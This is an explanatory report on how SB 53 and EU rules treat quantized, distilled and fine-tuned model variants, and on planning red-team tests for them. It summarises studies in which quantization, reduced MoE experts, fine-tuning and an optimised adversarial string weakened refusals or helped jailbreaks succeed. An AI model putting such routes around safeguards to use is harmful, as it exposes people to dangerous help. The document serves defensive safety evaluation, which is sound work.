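A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report must also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will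 contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer could base that decision on robustness, such as a measured rise in attack success, but the law doesn't require this. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework.

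### Three variants under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a 4-bit copy and a small distilled student model, both made by the original developer, and to an outsider's fine-tuned copy of a model with published weights.

| Rule | Developer's 4-bit copy | Distilled small model | Outsider's fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The same model, with the same provider | Probably a new model if it has its own large pre-training run | The outsider becomes the provider only above a third of the original compute |
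| Code of Practice, for signatories | The developer must update its risk report if new evidence undermines it | Applies if the student itself has systemic risk | Applies only if the outsider is a provider of a model with systemic risk and has signed |
| SB 53 | A new report if the developer's framework counts the change as substantial | A report if the student itself is a frontier model | No report unless the outsider's own training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations |

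If a 4-bit copy no longer refuses requests that the original model refused, that could be enough under the Code to undermine the reasons for accepting the original's risk. The developer would then have to revise its assessment, even though the copy has gained no new capabilities. But this duty depends on evidence of the lost refusals, and the rules don't specify a robustness test that every low-precision copy must pass.

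How laws treat distilled models depends partly on how developers count compute. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is well below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. However, under the Act's recitals, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts. If a teacher with 70 billion parameters generated all 2 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 2.8 × 10²³ operations and bring the student above the threshold. The student could still be far below the thresholds for systemic risk and for SB 53, even if its teacher exceeded both.

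When an outsider fine-tunes a model, the original provider remains responsible for the version it released, and a company that builds the fine-tuned copy into a product may have other duties under the AI Act. But in most cases, neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 would require the fine-tuner to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The ordinary fine-tuning that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than either threshold.

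## Planning red teaming for a family of variants

A developer with one hardened parent and several variants must decide how to divide its testing among them. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, takes skilled people a long time. The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. At that rate, one team would need 480 working days, or nearly two years, to evaluate the 24 Apertus models one after another. Developers who want to do less testing can apply the parent's result to its variants, or rely on filters shared by the whole family.

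### The case for testing every variant in full

A variant can have failures that its parent lacks, even when their weights are identical. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many small subnetworks ("experts"). Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per token, which takes a one-line change in common serving software. On Qwen1.5-MoE, using three experts instead of the usual four raised the success rate of a jailbreak that forbids refusals from 46.6% to 65.0%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, and its response to plain harmful requests didn't change overall. The same jailbreak became significantly more successful on two other models, but less successful on two more.

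Fine-tuning can create new weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes Foundation-Sec, a security model that detects malicious scripts better than Llama in ordinary tests. But it misses some scripts in which the attacker has disguised a command, for example by alternating capital and lowercase letters. Llama doesn't have this weakness, and test examples that resemble the training data don't reveal it.

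Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a short string that would make the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit original kept refusing. On 426 new requests, the string widened the gap in harmful compliance from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from the original refusing more often, since the copy's compliance rate rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%. The result shows that such attacks are possible, but this one was weak.

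The main objection to fully testing every variant is the time it takes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models. Even with ten variants, a team with 160 hours could spend only 16 on each and may end up testing all of them badly. Full testing of every variant is realistic for a small family, or where a single failure could do severe harm.

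### The case for inheriting the parent's result

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the AI risk advisory organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them under the Code.

The best argument for this approach is that a less capable model does less harm when it complies. Suppose a parent model answers 5% of requests for help with a weapon, and 60% of those answers would work. An attacker then gets working help 3% of the time. A small variant that answers 20% of the requests is less robust, but if only 10% of its answers would work, it is also less dangerous, because the attacker gets working help 2% of the time.

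This reasoning is sound for harms that require rare skills, provided the developer has measured the variant's skill in that field. It doesn't suit a 4-bit copy, which usually keeps most of its parent's ability. If 60% of that copy's answers would work and it answered 20% of requests, the attacker would get working help 12% of the time. The reasoning also doesn't suit harassment or encouragement of self-harm, which take little skill. In prompt injection, the danger comes from the model's access to emails and files, so a weak model with broad access can do great damage.

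Another problem with testing only what changed is that the developer may not know what changed. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products may unintentionally alter the model's refusals. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires companies that claim a model is as safe as a reference model to leave enough margin for measurement errors and missing information.

### The case for shared filters

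A company can screen the requests and answers of all its hosted models with the same filter. An improvement to the filter then protects the whole family, and the company can test the filter more thoroughly than it could test each model. Kumar and colleagues found that good guardrails made jailbreaks much less successful, which supports this approach.

A filter reduces the harm from a weak variant but doesn't make it as safe as its parent. If the filter stops 90% of harmful answers, users receive one 0.5% of the time from a parent that produces them 5% of the time, and 2% of the time from a variant that produces them 20% of the time. An attacker who finds a way past the filter faces only the variant's refusals. The filter may also work less well on the variant if the company tuned it on the parent's answers.

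Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists whether a release can be reversed among the factors that affect when a company should test. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights, so it has to finish testing before it publishes them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead.

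A developer can combine the three approaches. It can reuse the parent's results on dangerous capabilities for a variant that is measurably weaker, and it can rely on filters only for models it hosts. It should test refusals in every variant, but in stages, so that most variants don't need full red teaming.

### A staged procedure

1. Fix the exact file and serving set-up.
2. List every step between the parent and the variant.
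3. Replay the parent's saved attacks on both models.
4. Search for fresh attacks on both models, with equal budgets.
5. Compare the results with a margin set in advance.
6. Escalate to full red teaming if the variant fails.
7. Record what will trigger a retest.

The record for the first step should include a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents), the number format, the serving software, the number of experts per token and the precision of the cache. It should also include the prompt template, the system prompt, any filters and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Testers can easily depart from the real set-up for convenience. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports using quantized copies of some models to save resources, and warns that weaker guardrails in the copies may have inflated the number and severity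 of harms it found.

Temperature can affect how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 combinations of settings. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. If a developer tested the parent at a low temperature and the variant at a high one, the variant could look weaker solely because of the temperature difference.

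The developer should record the data used in each derivation step and whether it included refusals or attacks. This record shows which tests the variant needs.

The saved attacks should include some that failed on the parent, since using only successful attacks would bias the comparison in the variant's favour. They should also cover every type of harm, because a variant may have become weaker on only one subject. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues got their highest success rate by keeping the prompts that had broken the most models, but this left out more than a fifth of the harmful goals. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn covered every goal but lowered the success rate by 8.5 points. Full coverage is worth that reduction here. Replaying the attacks takes little time. Potraghloo and colleagues estimate that generating and judging answers to 1,416 requests takes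 minutes on one graphics card.

Fresh attacks take longer, but testers can discard weak ones early. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search that began with 1,500 combinations of attack techniques. The testers tried each combination on eight prompts per subject area and ran only the survivors on the full set. They made this selection separately for each model. A developer should likewise repeat the selection for each variant, since an attack that fails on the parent may work on the variant.

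Testers can also search for inputs that affect the two models differently. Agnihotri and colleagues' search, which took three hours on four graphics cards, rewarded strings that made the 4-bit copy comply and penalised those that also worked on the original. For fine-tuned security classifiers, *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* suggests removing the telltale words from malicious scripts and comparing how each model's confidence changes. If removing them makes the parent less confident that a script is malicious but the fine-tuned model more confident, testers should attack that type of command first.

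A fair comparison of two models requires the same number of attack attempts on each. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison in which one attack method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the other was judged on a single answer.

### Setting the margin before the test

A developer's rule can be to release a variant unless the test shows that it is worse than the margin allows, or to release it only if the test shows that it is within the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the variant's measured attack success rate is 2 points above the parent's, give or take 2. The true rise could be anywhere from 0 to 4 points, so the developer would release the variant under the first rule but not the second.

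In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules for an update that had to be good enough in each of 32 categories but was slightly worse than allowed in one. The first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The first rule is also easier to pass when the test is small and noisy.

The second rule needs more data. In the same paper's digit-recognition experiments, the rule rejected every update because the tests were too small to prove that any was good enough.

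When both models receive the same n attacks, the developer can calculate the highest plausible rise in attack success as

$$U = \frac{b-c}{n} + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here b is the number of attacks that succeed only on the variant, and c is the number that succeed only on the parent. The variant passes if U is below the margin. With the value 1.645, a variant whose true rise equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

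The margin should be larger than the chance differences between repeated tests of the same model. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, the attack success rate changed by up to 2.75 points. They used a margin of 3 points. A developer should choose a smaller margin for the most dangerous subjects and reduce the noise by repeating the test or using more requests.

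If the variant fails, the developer should keep the existing version in service while the variant is fully red-teamed. After repairing the variant, the developer should test it with new requests, because adjusting a model until it passes the same test may fix only the failures in that test.

The last step is to decide when to test again. An example safety framework by METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations during development and deployment. For a family of variants, the triggers should include any change to the weights, number format, serving settings, system prompt or available tools. A new attack that works on one variant should be added to the saved set of attacks for all the others.

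### Minimum tests for each type of change

Kadadekar used direct safety tests and rejected nine of 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, but only one of six versions in a common 4-bit GGUF format and none of the four 8-bit versions. The table therefore lists more tests for 4-bit versions than for 8-bit ones. "Standard tests" means plain harmful requests, the replay and a fresh search.

| Change | Minimum tests | Reason |
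|---|---|---|
| New serving setting, same weights | Plain requests and the replay | Faster settings can weaken refusals under a jailbreak without affecting plain requests |
| 8-bit copy | Standard tests | Refusals usually change little, but some 8-bit formats cause large losses |
| 4-bit copy | Standard tests, a search for attacks that work only on the copy, and a count of incoherent answers | Results depend on the method and the model, and broken text can distort the score |
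| Fine-tuned copy | Standard tests scored by type of harm, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and disguised inputs for the new job | Harmless data can weaken refusals on some subjects more than others |
| Distilled student | Full red teaming, with the replay as an early warning | The student is a new model, and its training may have included no refusals or attacks |
| Combined changes | All the tests for each change, run on the finished variant | Losses from separate steps don't add up predictably |

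A small developer that cannot afford full red teaming for each student could release students only through its own service, with filters and limited access to tools, until testing is complete.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has fully red-teamed a chat model and wants to release four variants: an 8-bit copy, a 4-bit copy, a copy fine-tuned for customer service, and a small distilled student. The developer has 1,200 saved attacks, each with a different harmful request. For the fresh attacks, it uses 600 other requests and allows 20 attempts at each. The margin is 3 points for both tests.

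| Model | Success of saved attacks | Highest plausible rise | Success of fresh attacks | Highest plausible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 8.0% | – | 12.0% | – |
| 8-bit copy | 8.3% | 1.2 points | 12.3% | 2.2 points |
| 4-bit copy | 8.5% | 1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.6 points |
| Fine-tuned copy | 9.0% | 2.1 points | 12.5% | 2.4 points |
| Distilled student | 9.5% | 2.9 points | 12.7% | 2.6 points |

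All four variants pass the replay. Of the 1,200 saved attacks, 38 that failed on the parent succeed on the 4-bit copy, and 32 that succeeded on the parent fail on the copy. The net rise is six successful attacks, or 0.5 percentage points, and the highest plausible rise is 1.6 points.

The fresh attacks succeed on 120 of the 600 requests against this copy, compared with 72 against the parent. They succeed only on the copy for 70 requests and only on the parent for 22. Even the lowest plausible rise in the success rate is 5.4 percentage points, so the copy clearly fails. The replay missed the weaknesses that rounding created.

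The developer releases the 8-bit and fine-tuned copies and sends the 4-bit copy for full red teaming. The student gets full red teaming regardless of its scores, which includes running fresh attacks against it. If full red teaming takes 160 hours per model, the time needed is as follows.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Fixing the set-up and preparing the saved attacks | 20 |
| Replay on five models, at 4 hours each | 20 |
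| Fresh attacks on the parent and three variants, at 30 hours each | 120 |
| Full red teaming of the student | 160 |
| Full red teaming of the 4-bit copy | 160 |
| Total | 480 |

Full red teaming of all four variants would take 640 hours, so the staged plan saves 160 hours, or a quarter. If the 4-bit copy had passed, the plan would have saved 320 hours. If the fine-tuned copy had failed along with the 4-bit copy, the plan would have saved nothing. Staged testing is therefore worthwhile when most variants pass, as one might expect in a family with many 8-bit copies.

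The plan can also reject a variant that is exactly as robust as the parent. With 600 requests and about as many changed outcomes as the 8-bit copy had, such a variant would fail the fresh test about one time in six. More requests would reduce that risk but take more hours.

### What each shortcut can miss

A developer who stopped after the replay would have released the 4-bit copy. A large number of changed outcomes in both directions is a warning sign, even if they nearly cancel out. On the 4-bit copy, 70 of the 1,200 outcomes changed. To interpret that number, the developer has to know how many outcomes change when the same test is run twice on the parent. Potraghloo and colleagues found that two runs of the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE differed on 20 of 472 requests. Many changed outcomes are a good reason to search a variant first, but they don't prove that it is weak. The fine-tuned copy in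 the example had 68 and passed the fresh attacks.

Quick checks can miss moderate losses of safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scan of a model's internal activations that takes 10 to 40 seconds, and a test with 20 harmful requests that takes two to three minutes. At three minutes each, testing 2,700 variants would take 135 hours of computing. The test could find models that have lost most of their safety training, but a variant that answers 8% of harmful requests would still have a 19% chance of refusing all 20. An internal scan can't catch what the test misses in quantized models, since Kadadekar's internal measurements failed to separate the dangerous versions from the rest.

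Ordinary quality scores can hide lost refusals, so Kadadekar built an index of refusal wording to serve as a warning sign. It tracks how often the most common opening appears, how many different openings there are, how evenly the model uses them, and how long the refusals are. Using the index, Kadadekar flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous quantized versions for direct safety testing and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. Simply comparing refusal rates identified eight of the ten. However, Kadadekar built the index from the same 45 versions, so a developer would have to recalibrate it for a new family, and a low score doesn't prove that a version is safe.

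A variant that inherits the parent's result may have a failure that nobody notices until someone tests it. The developer can look for these failures by occasionally choosing an exempt variant at random and red-teaming it in full. If the testers find attacks that work on it but not on the parent, the other exempt variants need testing too.

When the parent and the variant share a filter, the developer can send both the same attacks and use the filter's records to count how many of each model's answers it blocks. If it blocks many more of the variant's answers, the variant is probably refusing less on its own, even if the finished product looks equally safe. Equal counts don't rule out a problem, because the filter may be missing harmful answers that the variant words differently. People should therefore read a sample of the answers that got through.
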